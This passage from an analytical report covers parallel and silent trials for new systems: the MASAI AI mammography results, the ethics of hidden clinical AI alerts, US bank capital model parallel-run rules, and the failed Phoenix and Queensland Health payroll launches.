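| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was a non-inferiority test. The researchers had decided in advance that the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 20 percent higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. *The Lancet*'s press release, republished as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), calls the result a 12 percent reduction, which overstates it because the interval also allows for an 18 percent increase. The trial does support the more modest conclusion that the AI group needed 44 percent less reading work with no large increase in interval cancers, which matters to a health service short of radiologists.

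Screening also found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have turned up at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused harm. The higher sensitivity does not settle this, since every detected cancer counts as a success when sensitivity is calculated. Kristina Lång, the lead researcher, wants to follow the same women through further screening rounds. Deaths from breast cancer, the outcome that matters most, would take much longer to count.

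The results come from one country, one type of mammography machine, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. They may not hold for less experienced radiologists, or for those who have lost skill after years of reading fewer images. Gommers also stresses that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

Few medical AI products have evidence of this quality. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. The researchers found a study of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions for only three of the devices.

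Part of the reason is that trials take a long time. MASAI's final results appeared almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and Fosset and colleagues object that a model may be out of date before a conventional trial ends. They recommend continuous monitoring and trial designs that can accommodate updates. A hospital with good trial evidence for one version can also run the next version silently beside it to check that the new one is at least as accurate. This would not prove that patients benefit equally, because radiologists may react differently to the new version's marks, but it's far quicker than another trial of 100,000 women.

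### Consent to a silent trial

Ethics review of silent trials varies. In Toronto, the hospital reviewed and approved the study but did not require written consent from parents. Singapore General Hospital decided that the silent test in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) needed no ethics approval because it was a quality assessment. An English test of software for chest X-rays went ahead as a "service evaluation", according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, which follows American rules, calls for a shortened ethics review, a formal decision on whether the system is a medical device and a check for bias.

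Asking each patient for consent may be unnecessary because the trial does not change anyone's care, and it may distort the results if patients who refuse differ from those who agree. However, the hospital is using patients' records to test a product, possibly for a company's benefit, and about a third of the families in the Toronto survey did not support AI in their care. The hospital could respect these concerns with little effort by posting a notice in the clinic and offering an easy way to opt out. Penda used data only from patients who had signed its general consent form, which covered about 78 percent of eligible visits. These patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study, but none did.

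But a patient who agrees to share data has not thereby agreed to have warnings hidden from the clinician. The ethics committee required no separate consent for Penda's study, partly because patients received the care they would have had during the phased rollout anyway. That argument is fair while nobody knows whether the warnings are any good, but it weakens as evidence accumulates that they are.

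### When a hidden alert may be right

At the start of a silent trial, a hospital has little reason to act on the model's output. If the Toronto doctors had followed their model in 2020, they would have treated every swollen kidney as obstructed. Even a widely used product can be unreliable. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At one large hospital, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Doctors who answered every alert would have had less time for other patients.

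Penda's hidden alerts were more informative. Across both groups, physicians found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits whose last treatment signal was red, compared with 34 percent where it was green. In the shadow group, about 40 percent of visits, or roughly 7,600, ended with some red alert that no clinician had seen. Many of those patients might have received better care if the clinician had seen the alert. Still, Penda did not have the physicians' ratings at the time, and showing the alerts had made little difference in the first month. The comparison also had an end date, 11 weeks after it began. A silent trial without one could deprive patients of a useful tool indefinitely.

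A hospital can avoid knowingly ignoring a warning by letting nobody read the outputs until the trial is over. This protects the comparison but makes the patient no safer. In the English X-ray study, researchers reviewed the outputs afterwards with anonymised data, which is good for privacy. But if a reviewer notices a possible tumour that the radiologist missed, nobody can trace the patient if the data are truly anonymous. The hospital could call that patient back if the records were coded instead and someone outside the research team held the key.

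As a compromise, nurses and junior doctors in the Singapore test made their decisions before putting their questions to the chatbot. A clinician who then sees a worrying answer can still reconsider, but the answers may influence later decisions, as they might for benefit clerks.

For a trial that must stay fully silent, the hospital can write a rescue rule before the trial begins. The rule would specify which outputs are serious enough for immediate review by a clinician who is not treating the patient. The reviewer would check the medical record and alert the treating team only if the record itself shows danger. The hospital then acts on evidence that any doctor would accept, and a faulty model can't lead to tests for dozens of healthy patients. The researchers should report every rescue separately, because it may prevent the outcome that would have shown the model was right.

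How quickly the reviewer has to check alerts depends on the disease. For hydronephrosis, a weekly check would probably be enough, since the next ultrasound is usually months away. Sepsis can kill within hours, so someone would have to be on call day and night. A hospital that cannot staff this review for a few of the most serious alerts will also struggle to respond to every alert once the model goes live.

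## Meeting a legal requirement for a parallel run: bank capital models

McCradden's proposal to make silent trials mandatory has a precedent in American banking. Since April 2008, the largest US banks have had to run their own risk models beside the regulators' formula for at least a year before they can use the models' results to calculate their capital requirements. The bank's supervisor decides when that period ends.

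### What a capital ratio measures

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. The bank lends this money out along with its customers' deposits, but losses reduce its capital first. If a bank with $15 million of capital loses $10 million on bad loans, it can still repay its depositors.

Regulators therefore set a minimum for capital in relation to a bank's loans and other assets, and they count risky assets more heavily:

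capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

To find its risk-weighted assets, the bank multiplies each loan by a *risk weight* and adds up the results. Under the older approach, regulators fix the weights, for example at 100 percent for a loan to a company and 50 percent for many home loans. The basic minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets is 8 percent, and large banks need buffers on top of that.

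Fixed weights are easy to check but crude, since a loan to a thriving company counts as much as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. In December 2007, US regulators issued rules for the *advanced approaches*, under which a bank uses its own records to estimate how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would then lose. The bank enters these estimates into the regulators' formula and also builds a statistical model of its *operational risk*, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems and lawsuits.

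Suppose a bank estimates that 1 percent of a group of home loans will default in an average year, and that it will lose 20 percent of the money on each. The regulators' formula works out how many would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Here that is about 11 percent. The formula then subtracts the 1 percent that the bank should expect anyway:

risk weight = (11% − 1%) × 20% × 12.5 = 25%

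Multiplying by 12.5, which is 1 divided by the 8 percent minimum, converts an amount of capital into a weight. This example leaves out the general 6 percent that the regulators also added to the total for credit risk. If the bank had estimated average defaults at half a percent, the weight would have been about 16 percent, so a small change in an estimate can change the result a lot.

The table compares the two approaches for a bank with $200 million of loans. The modelled weight for company loans is made up.

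| | Amount lent | Fixed weight | Risk-weighted assets | Modelled weight | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $100m | 100% | $100m | 60% | $60m |
| Home loans | $100m | 50% | $50m | 25% | $25m |
| Total | $200m | | $150m | | $85m |

If the bank has $15 million of capital, its capital ratio is 10 percent with the fixed weights and 17.6 percent with its own model. The 8 percent minimum comes to $12 million with the fixed weights and $6.8 million with the model. The bank could use the $5.2 million difference to support more lending or pay it out to shareholders.

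Unlike a payroll clerk, who has nothing to gain from a low figure, a bank benefits from a low capital requirement and also builds the model that calculates it. This is a good reason to let somebody else decide on the cutover.

### The rule step by step

The eCFR's *Qualification process*, an online text of the federal regulations, sets out the rule for national banks, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises. A bank that becomes subject to the advanced approaches has six months to adopt a written plan, which must cover every subsidiary and every type of lending, at home and abroad. It may leave out business lines only if they are immaterial even when taken together.

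The bank's plan has to assess where the bank falls short of the requirements, say what it will do about each gap, and give measurable milestones, delivery dates and a budget. The board of directors has to approve the plan, so the directors cannot easily claim later that they did not know how much work the parallel run would involve.

The bank sends the plan and the minutes of the board's approval to its supervisor at least 60 days before the run starts. The supervisor may waive the notice, but the rule has no provision for waiving the run itself. According to the *Interagency Statement* that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and three other regulators issued in 2008, an approved plan is the only explicit condition for starting. But the regulators advised banks to wait until they expected to meet all the requirements for four quarters in a row. By then the systems should need only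 minor changes, so the run is meant to show that a finished system works.

The run lasts at least four consecutive calendar quarters. Each quarter the bank calculates its ratios under both approaches and reports them to the supervisor. Only the older approach determines how much capital the bank needs, which makes this a shadow deployment. The quarterly reports on the models stay confidential during the run.

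To pass, a bank must meet the supervisor's qualification requirements, which include thorough validation of the models. The two approaches measure risk differently, so their ratios don't have to match, and a gap as wide as the one between 10 and 17.6 percent need not mean that either calculation contains a mistake. The supervisor therefore has no use for a match rate like the one in the Phoenix tests. The FDIC statement lists the minimum evidence as the plan with its self-assessment, the quarterly reports, and an internal audit report to the board on the controls around the system.

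Before a bank can use its models to calculate its required capital, the supervisor has to find that the bank fully meets the requirements and can keep meeting them, and that it has completed a satisfactory parallel run. The supervisor then tells the bank what date to start.

The original plan also limited how quickly a bank's requirement could fall after the run. For at least a year, the bank could not count its risk-weighted assets as less than 95 percent of the figure under the older approach. The limit would then drop to 90 percent for at least another year, and to 85 percent for at least a third. For the bank in the table, the minimum would fall from $12 million to $11.4 million, $10.8 million and $10.2 million, and only then to $6.8 million. Each step needed the supervisor's permission, and the whole process would have taken at least four years.

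A bank must keep meeting the requirements after the parallel run. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Ongoing qualification* is the matching rule for institutions under the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It requires a bank to report any system change that materially alters its risk-weighted assets, and any significant change to its modelling assumptions. If the bank stops meeting the requirements, the Federal Reserve notifies it in writing, and the bank must submit a satisfactory plan for complying again. The Federal Reserve can also order changes to the calculation if the result doesn't reflect the bank's risks.

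The rule does not require such a bank to repeat the parallel run. The bank can keep using a model that no longer qualifies while repairing it, which would be worrying if the model alone determined the bank's capital.

### Six years for a one-year minimum

The rule took effect on 1 April 2008. Banks that were already large enough had until 1 October to adopt a plan, which had to name a date no later than 1 April 2011 for first using the models. To complete four quarters of parallel running by then, these banks would have had to start by April 2010.

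No bank finished on that timetable. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014) announced the first eight exits on 21 February 2014: Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, Northern Trust, State Street and U.S. Bancorp. They began using the models in the second quarter of 2014, six years after the rule took effect. Wells Fargo followed a year later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit Wells Fargo to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2015). Banker & Tradesman reported that Bank of America would start in the fourth quarter of 2015.

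The announcements don't include the banks' start dates. A bank that started in April 2010 and left with the first group would have spent almost four years in a parallel run that had to last at least one. Others may have started later, because a supervisor can extend the deadline. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies only in September 2008, so their three years began later than the other banks'.

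Part of the delay may come from the word "consecutive". A supervisor who was dissatisfied with a quarter could decline to count it, and the bank then needed four more good ones. Suppose a bank has a 70 percent chance of satisfying its supervisor in any one quarter. The average wait for four satisfactory quarters in a row is

(1 − 0.7⁴) / (0.3 × 0.7⁴) ≈ 10.5 quarters

or more than two and a half years. With a 60 percent chance, the average wait is over four years. Real quarters are not independent, since a fault lasts until somebody repairs it, but the calculation shows how easily a one-year minimum can stretch. The rule also puts no limit on the number of attempts, which makes a lucky pass more likely.

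The banks also had to prepare for changing rules. In July 2013, seven months before the first banks left the parallel run, regulators finalised new capital rules that revised both the advanced approaches and the older calculation.

Banks probably had less reason to hurry, too. After the financial crisis, Congress required the older approach to remain as a permanent floor, so a bank that finished its run could no longer expect to need less capital. It would still have to satisfy the supervisor eventually, but it had little to lose by delaying. The quarterly reports were confidential, so an outsider can't tell how much of the delay came from weak models, strict supervisors or banks with little to gain.

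### Two calculations after the exit

The reductions to 95, 90 and 85 percent never took place as planned. The law firm memo *Bank Regulatory Capital* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) traces the present system to the Collins Amendment, a section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that regulators implemented in 2011. The largest banks calculate their ratios under both approaches, and the lower ratio must meet the minimum.

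The bank in the table would thus have left its parallel run with the same $12 million requirement as before. Its model could raise that requirement but not lower it. If its operational risk model added $80 million to its risk-weighted assets, a charge the fixed weights don't include, the modelled total would rise to $165 million and its capital ratio would fall to 9.1 percent, below the 10 percent under the older approach. The bank would then need $13.2 million in capital.

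This arrangement protects well against a model that underestimates risk, because the older approach corrects for the error even if nobody notices it. But a bank that has spent years on its models gains nothing when they correctly estimate low risk. The double work was also meant to last only a few quarters, but it has continued for more than twelve years since the first banks exited the parallel run.

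#### The 2026 proposal

On 19 March 2026, regulators proposed that the largest banks use one set of capital calculations instead of two, according to the OCC's *Agencies Request Comment on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). These banks would stop using both the older approach and their own models for credit and operational risk.

Regulators would again set the weights, in more detail than before. As Sullivan & Cromwell explain, a loan to a company that the bank rates as investment grade would get a weight of 65 percent instead of 100. The weight of a home loan would depend mainly on its size relative to the value of the property. For operational risk, the bank would use figures from its financial statements. It could still use models for *market risk*, the risk of losses on its trading. Its internal ratings would still determine which companies qualify for the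 lower weight, provided the rating system meets validation standards.

Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, welcomed an end to "calculating risk weights using multiple methodologies in parallel". The Federal Reserve's governors approved the proposals six to one, with Michael Barr voting against. The regulators estimate that the changes for the largest banks, together with related changes to stress tests and to a surcharge on the most important ones, would lower the largest banks' requirement for the highest-quality capital by about 4.8 percent.

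Two of the regulators' reasons for the proposal were to reduce burden and to make banks more consistent with each other. The parallel runs were poorly suited to checking consistency. Each bank compared its model with the fixed weights on its own loans, so two banks could both pass while giving the same borrower very different weights. A supervisor could detect such differences by sending every bank the same file of imaginary loans. The proposal therefore shows that a system can pass a parallel run and still turn out not to be worth keeping, but it is not evidence that the models failed their runs.

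As of early December 2026, the change was not final. Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote by the end of the year. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites the official notice, dates the vote to 10 December. The final text may differ from the March version, and the requirement for a parallel run remains law until new rules take effect.

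### Testing models against what happened

The capital rule requires banks to run two calculations side by side, but comparing the results alone can't show which calculation measures risk better. Four ordinary quarters are far too few to observe a loss expected once in a thousand years. A bank can more easily check the estimates that go into the calculation, such as the share of borrowers who default in a normal year.

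This work is part of *model validation*, in which people independent enough to be objective check whether a model does what the bank needs. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on it, known as SR 11-7. One method it described was *parallel outcomes analysis*, in which a bank that has adjusted a model compares forecasts from both the original and adjusted versions with what happens. If the adjusted model doesn't do better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. This standard is stricter than the non-inferiority test, which allows a new system to do slightly worse.

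Suppose a bank runs both versions of a default model on 10,000 loans and waits a year.

| Group of loans | Number of loans | Defaults forecast by original | Defaults forecast by adjusted model | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6,000 | 30 | 60 | 54 |
| Medium risk | 3,000 | 60 | 90 | 87 |
| High risk | 1,000 | 110 | 90 | 112 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 240 | 253 |

The adjusted model forecast 13 too few defaults in total, compared with 53 too few for the original, which is a reason to switch. But for the high-risk loans, the original was almost exactly right, while the adjusted model forecast 90 defaults and there were 112. If 90 were the correct forecast and borrowers defaulted independently, 112 or more defaults would happen only about once in a hundred years. The bank could use the adjusted model for the other two groups and keep the original for the high-risk loans until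 it finds the fault.

Without the last column, the bank would know only that the two models differ by 40 defaults. The comparison has to use loans from after the adjustment, because earlier loans may have guided the adjustment. Even then, results from a calm year give little evidence of which model would do better in a recession, when many borrowers default for the same reason.

#### What changed in April 2026

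On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they consider most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's results with real events, and mentions several forms of it, but not parallel outcomes analysis. A bank may still do it, and the guidance recommends comparing a model with other models where practical. But a bank could now follow the guidance closely without testing the old and new versions on the same cases. That seems a loss, since the method takes little effort when both versions already exist.

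The new guidance is explicitly not enforceable. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The capital rule, by contrast, makes validation a legal condition for using the advanced approaches. If regulators abolish those approaches for credit risk, that condition will no longer apply there, and many lending models will be subject only to the guidance.

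SR 26-2 also allows for cases where a bank uses a model before it has finished validating it, such as when a business need is urgent. The bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limits, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. This is reasonable in a real emergency such as the start of the pandemic in 2020, when a model fitted to ordinary years could have been worse than a hasty replacement. But managers who are behind schedule can also call a need urgent. The guidance sets no deadline for finishing the validation, though a bank can set its own before it switches the model on.

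The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but it does cover other kinds of AI. The Federal Reserve calls the two excluded kinds "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, notes that regulators have committed to asking for information on how banks use both, and that banks may include them in their own model controls in the meantime.

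The exclusion affects the systems most likely to take over work from bank staff. The guidance applies when a bank replaces one statistical default model with another, but it contains no advice on how, or for how long, to compare an AI agent that reads loan applications with the officers who used to read them.

### A formula instead of a staff

The parallel run for bank capital was manageable largely because the model was meant to replace a formula. No clerks had worked out the risk weights by judgement, and nobody's job depended on whether the bank passed.

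The long survival of the older approach at the banks is weak evidence that a benefits agency could return to its clerks years after a switch. The older approach is a formula, which takes little work to keep. Once the data are in order, a computer can apply its fixed weights to another million loans overnight. Clerks who spend half an hour on each claim would need 500 hours to decide another 1,000, and over the years they can forget how to do the work or leave for another employer.

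The comparison is also simpler. Fixed weights, unlike clerks, give the same answer whatever the model's result, so the bank doesn't need to hide either result while calculating the other. But no expert can tell the bank which estimate of its losses in a very bad year is right, whereas an agency can ask an expert about the right answer to a claim.

An agency could usefully adopt other parts of the rule by requiring a budgeted plan before the start, keeping the old result in force throughout, and having an outside body approve the cutover and receive notice of later changes. Its supervisor would also have to check each quarter whether the clerks were still working properly, which a bank supervisor doesn't have to do for the formula. If a third of the clerks left during the run and nobody replaced them, the new system might pass only because the remaining clerks could no longer keep up.

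## Deciding whether to switch over: lessons from payroll and benefits systems

A large American bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own models for regulatory purposes. Most organisations that replace a payroll or benefits system decide for themselves whether to switch over, and the people who decide are often the ones who built the new system.

Organizations can decide badly even with plenty of evidence. Two notorious payroll systems, in Queensland in 2010 and in Canada in 2016, went live after testers had reported well over a hundred faults.

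### What to settle before the results arrive

Before its parallel run begins, the payroll office with 2,000 employees should decide on the exit criteria, how to grade defects, who can stop the launch, and how to go back to the old process.

Exit criteria work only if the data can show whether the candidate system has met them. "Payroll results are satisfactory" leaves too much to the judgment of whoever is at the meeting. The office could require that, in two consecutive months, the candidate produces a payslip for every employee and makes no more than two errors. It should also write down what happens if the candidate makes three, so that people don't negotiate the consequences after a criterion is missed.

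No large system is free of defects, so teams need to grade them. The grade should depend on how a defect affects people, not on how hard it is to repair. A fault that leaves one employee without wages has to be fixed before the switch, even if a misspelled heading on all 2,000 payslips is left until later.

Many defects have a *workaround*, a manual step that gets the right result despite the fault, but these steps can take a lot of time. If one takes five minutes for each of 200 part-time staff, it adds nearly 17 hours to every payroll, and ten such workarounds would occupy a full-time clerk for the whole month. The office therefore needs a limit on the total time workarounds take, as well as a grade for each defect.

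The person who can stop the launch should be someone whose budget and reputation do not depend on the launch date. This person should get the results directly from the testers and give written reasons for either going ahead or stopping.

To go back to the old system, an office has to restart the software and bring its records up to date. If it switches in April and returns in June, someone has to add two months of pay rises, new starters and tax totals. The office should rehearse this, and it should keep the option of going back until the new system has handled its first difficult payroll.

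### Phoenix, 2016

Canada's federal government had none of these safeguards working when it launched Phoenix, the pay system that Dayforce is now meant to replace. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) explains how that happened, using project records and the emails of ten senior executives.

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. It also decided to move the pay work of 46 of those departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The centre's 550 positions, 460 of them for pay advisers, would replace about 1,200 pay adviser positions. The government expected to save about $70 million a year from 2016–17, mostly from these job cuts and automation.

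#### Fewer functions and no trial

In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, had approved $155 million. The three executives in charge never asked for the other $119 million, although it was less than two years of the expected savings. Instead, they removed or postponed more than 100 functions and cut staff and testing. One of the missing functions was processing retroactive pay, which is owed, for example, to someone who has temporarily done a more senior job. The executives planned to add the missing functions once all 101 organisations had switched.

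Exit criteria offer little protection when the project can shorten the list of requirements, because a system with less to do can pass more easily. Phoenix did not meet even its shortened list. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible, had identified 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. The auditors checked 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20 percent had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. In total, about 46 of the 111, or two in five, were missing or known to be faulty.

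The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole. It invited only six departments and agencies to the final testing by pay advisers, and it did not complete that testing. Four of the six told the auditors that it was unclear what counted as a pass.

One department was due to pilot Phoenix before the others. The old system would have continued to calculate everyone's actual pay, so this pilot was closer to a shadow deployment. In June 2015 the executives cancelled it because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions. There was no time for a later trial without delaying the launch. Those defects were a good reason to delay the launch instead, and the executives didn't assess what skipping the trial would mean.

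#### Too few pay advisers

The pay centre was in trouble well before Phoenix arrived. Many experienced advisers had not wanted to move to Miramichi, so much of the staff was new. By July 2015 the department knew how far the centre had fallen short.

| | Employee files per adviser | Files that 460 advisers could handle |
|---|---|---|
| In the departments, before the move | 184 | about 85,000 |
| Expected at the pay centre with the old system | 200 | 92,000 |
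| Actual figure in July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 |
| Expected with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |

The centre already had 92,000 files, and another 92,000 were coming. Phoenix would have had to make each adviser more than two and a half times as productive, even though it lacked some of the automatic calculations meant to save time. The executives changed neither the forecast nor the number of advisers.

#### Warnings that led nowhere

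In January 2016, departments reported that hundreds of employees might get the wrong pay or none because of errors in the data the project had transferred. The department nevertheless rated them all as ready in its summary charts for February. It could not explain to the auditors how it had arrived at some of those ratings.

Concerns from departments had already led the Treasury Board's staff to hire Gartner, a consulting firm. On 11 February, 13 days before the launch, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple and doing a real parallel run with the old system. The executives did not consider this advice before they launched Phoenix.

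They preferred a second outside review, which concluded that Phoenix was ready. They had approved the reviewers' questions and the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. Even so, the reviewers recorded serious concerns about security and the lack of tested contingency plans, which are hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

Nobody outside the project was in a position to stop it. The deputy minister, the department's most senior official, received information about Phoenix only from the three executives. Internal auditors planned four audits and did none. On 29 January the project team told a committee of more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers from across the government that Phoenix had more than 100 unresolved defects, all with manual solutions. The committee had no power over the decision to launch. On 18 February the executives told their own deputy minister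 that everything was ready, without mentioning the serious problems they knew about. The auditors found no record of anyone formally deciding to launch.

The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before it launched Phoenix and never tested the plan. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix broke down, rather than if it ran but paid people the wrong amounts. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would stay in use while staff dealt with the problem.

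#### What followed

Thirty-four departments and agencies switched over on 24 February 2016 and the other 67 on 21 April. The original plan had left seven months between the two groups, but the actual gap was only eight weeks. This gave the project team little chance to learn from the first group before the second switched over.

On 6 April 2016, between the two launches, about 30 percent of employees had an error in their pay, and a year later 51 percent did. Phoenix had already been in use for six weeks by the first date, so the 30 percent is not a baseline for the old system. At the end of June 2017, more than $520 million in overpayments and underpayments still had to be corrected, and departments had over 494,500 unprocessed pay requests.

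The auditors called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight. The failure seems easier to understand given that a delay would have required the executives to ask for more money, admit that the savings would come late and find advisers to run the old system, after their own plan had removed many of them.

### Queensland Health, 2010

Queensland's health department did compare its old and new payrolls, and it had written exit criteria. It then weakened both.

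The department paid about 78,000 people every fortnight under 13 sets of employment conditions, with more than 200 allowances. Its old payroll software, LATTICE, dated from 1997. In December 2007 the state hired IBM, which was to replace LATTICE by August 2008 for about $6 million. The new system went live on 14 March 2010.

#### The pay comparison

According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010), the project compared individual pays only once, in July 2009, for a sample of 10 percent of employees. After the first stage of this testing and some adjustments, the two systems still differed by $1.2 million. The audit doesn't make clear whether that difference was for the sample or the whole payroll. It would be nearly 6 percent of a fortnight's pay for the sample, or 0.6 percent for the whole payroll.

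The project changed the software many times over the following eight months without comparing individual pays again. In February 2010 it compared only average fortnightly totals, and it left out casual staff and overtime, which included some of the hardest pay to calculate. This time the difference was just $30,000, but totals can hide errors in individual pays. After the launch, casual staff reported significant problems with their rosters and pay.

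SAP, which made the new payroll software, had recommended comparing a full pay run from both systems before the launch. The project's board refused because it considered the task too large and complex. This was narrower than Gartner's advice in Canada, since SAP asked for a comparison before the switch and not for the old system to keep running afterwards. (The word "parallel" also has a second meaning in the audit report: the testers complained that the project was fixing defects and running tests "in parallel", or at the same time.)

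The refusal was understandable but poorly justified. Complex pay rules make a full comparison laborious, but they also make a sample likely to miss something. If a full comparison was impossible, the board could have tested the final version on a smaller sample that included every type of employee. The auditors found that it did nothing to make up for the missing test.

#### How the pass mark moved

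The state later appointed a retired judge to investigate. His report, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), describes in detail how the system passed its final tests. The project had divided defects into four grades and decided in advance which ones would block the launch.

| Grade | Meaning | Original exit criterion | Criterion after December 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
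| 1 | A whole function fails and there is no way around it | None may remain | None may remain |
| 2 | A major function fails, or someone's pay is wrong | None may remain | May remain with a plan to manage them |
| 3 | A small part fails, but there is a workaround | May remain | May remain with a plan to manage them |
| 4 | The fault is cosmetic | May remain | May remain with a plan to manage them |

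In the third of four rounds of user testing, the testers recorded 1,003 defects, 691 of them in grade 2. In the fourth, they recorded another 1,007, including 14 in grade 1 and 805 in grade 2. Brett Cowan, the test manager, estimated that about a fifth were duplicates or false alarms, and IBM's testing manager gave a similar figure for grade 2.

The board and its working groups moved many defects from grade 2 to grade 3. Downgrading a defect can be legitimate if there is a good workaround, but a briefing note from July 2009 contained no such justification. One of the downgraded defects slowed the software that published staff rosters. It was still present at launch, and the auditors found that it contributed to the delays that followed.

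On 24 December 2009 the parties amended the contract to relax the criterion for grade 2 and to declare that the system had passed.

Cowan's final report, dated 27 January 2010, counted 26 known defects in grades 1 and 2. His team had tested about 60 percent of the system's functions, which the department's testing consultants considered good practice. But Cowan also spoke of 227 major functional faults. At the same rate, the untested 40 percent would have contained about 150 more. Cowan offered the board a choice between delaying for a full test and accepting an unknown number of faults in live use. Five days before the report, the board had agreed to leave the test stage.

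The system had also failed an earlier test. In late 2008 it had to complete its Sunday processing within eight hours and its Monday processing within six, but it took more than eight and a half hours on Sunday and over ten on Monday. A committee allowed it to proceed because IBM had a plan to speed it up. After the launch, overnight processing took longer than expected and left staff less time to correct people's pay before payday.

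Some flexibility in exit criteria is reasonable, because people learn things during testing that nobody knew at the start. A board might discover, for example, that a criterion is blocking the launch because of a report that no one reads. If the board changes the criterion, it should record the reason, get approval from someone outside the project and keep the original result on file. In Queensland, the board included senior people from IBM, which was both the project's main supplier and its manager.

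#### A way back that closed too early

The cutover plan allowed the department to return to LATTICE, but only until the new system produced its first pay. That pay run, on 24 March, went fairly well. According to Jane Stewart, a senior official at the state's technology agency, it involved no corrections to earlier fortnights. Those corrections began with the second pay run in April, when the software slowed down further and errors piled up in the data passing between its two main parts.

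So the option to return to the old system expired before the new one had done one of its hardest regular jobs. Keeping that option open for three or four pay runs would have required staff to enter rosters and changes twice, when they could barely enter them once. A board can plan for this extra work only by hiring help in advance or switching a smaller group first.

Many employees went without pay for a time or received the wrong amount. iTnews' *QLD Health payroll bungle to cost $1.25 billion* reports more than 35,000 payroll anomalies. The figure in its headline is the accounting firm KPMG's estimate of costs up to 2017, which seems to include years of running the payroll as well as repairing it, and so covers more than the bad launch. The state's premier, Newman (2013), told parliament that the system still needed more than 800 people to process each fortnight's pay.

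### Why projects lean towards launching

The managers in both cases knew about many of the defects. They also faced pressures that almost any large project creates.

The cost of delaying a launch is easy to see. Margaret Berenyi, a Queensland board member, said each extra month could cost $1 million. Nobody could give a similar figure for launching with hundreds of possible faults, so that risk was easier to leave out of the discussion. The cost of delay would also have appeared in the project's accounts, whereas a failed launch would first hurt nurses and cleaners, who had no seat on the board.

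Money already spent adds to the pressure. Economists call this a *sunk cost*. It can't be recovered whatever the managers decide, so it shouldn't affect the decision. In Queensland, Natalie MacDonald, a senior official, told the inquiry that the project was "so far in that you had to actually keep going". But some of what she and her colleagues feared was a real future cost. If the project had stopped, experienced people would have left, and replacing them would have taken time and money. A board should take that expense into account.

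Savings can be even harder to give up once they are in the budget. The Canadian executives told deputy ministers that a delay was risky because there was too little money and too few pay advisers to keep the old system running. The government had cut both before the launch, on the assumption that the new system would work, and this turned an optional launch date into something close to a deadline. An organisation that wants a free choice at the end of a parallel run should not cut posts in the old process, or promise savings from it, until after the cutover.

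Tired people also want a project to end, and a risk assessment for the Queensland board listed staff fatigue and "project exhaustion" among the reasons not to delay. David Manfield, an expert witness at the inquiry, summed up the attitude as "Plan A or die".

An outside decision-maker can resist these pressures better than the project team, but only if there is time to act. To act on a warning 13 days before launch, like Gartner's, managers would have to reverse arrangements that thousands of people have already made. It helps to make the real decision two or three months earlier and use the final meeting only to confirm that nothing has become worse.

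### When the old system is failing

The Queensland board had a serious argument for going ahead. The supplier had stopped supporting LATTICE in 2008, and the software could not handle some new pay agreements. Each fortnight, staff had to rework the pay of more than 15,000 people, about 20 percent of the total. If LATTICE had failed, the department might have been unable to pay anyone.

An early project document had promised that the new system would be about as accurate as the old one, or better. That was a sensible standard, because the old system was so poor that requiring no errors at all before switching could have delayed a better one for years.

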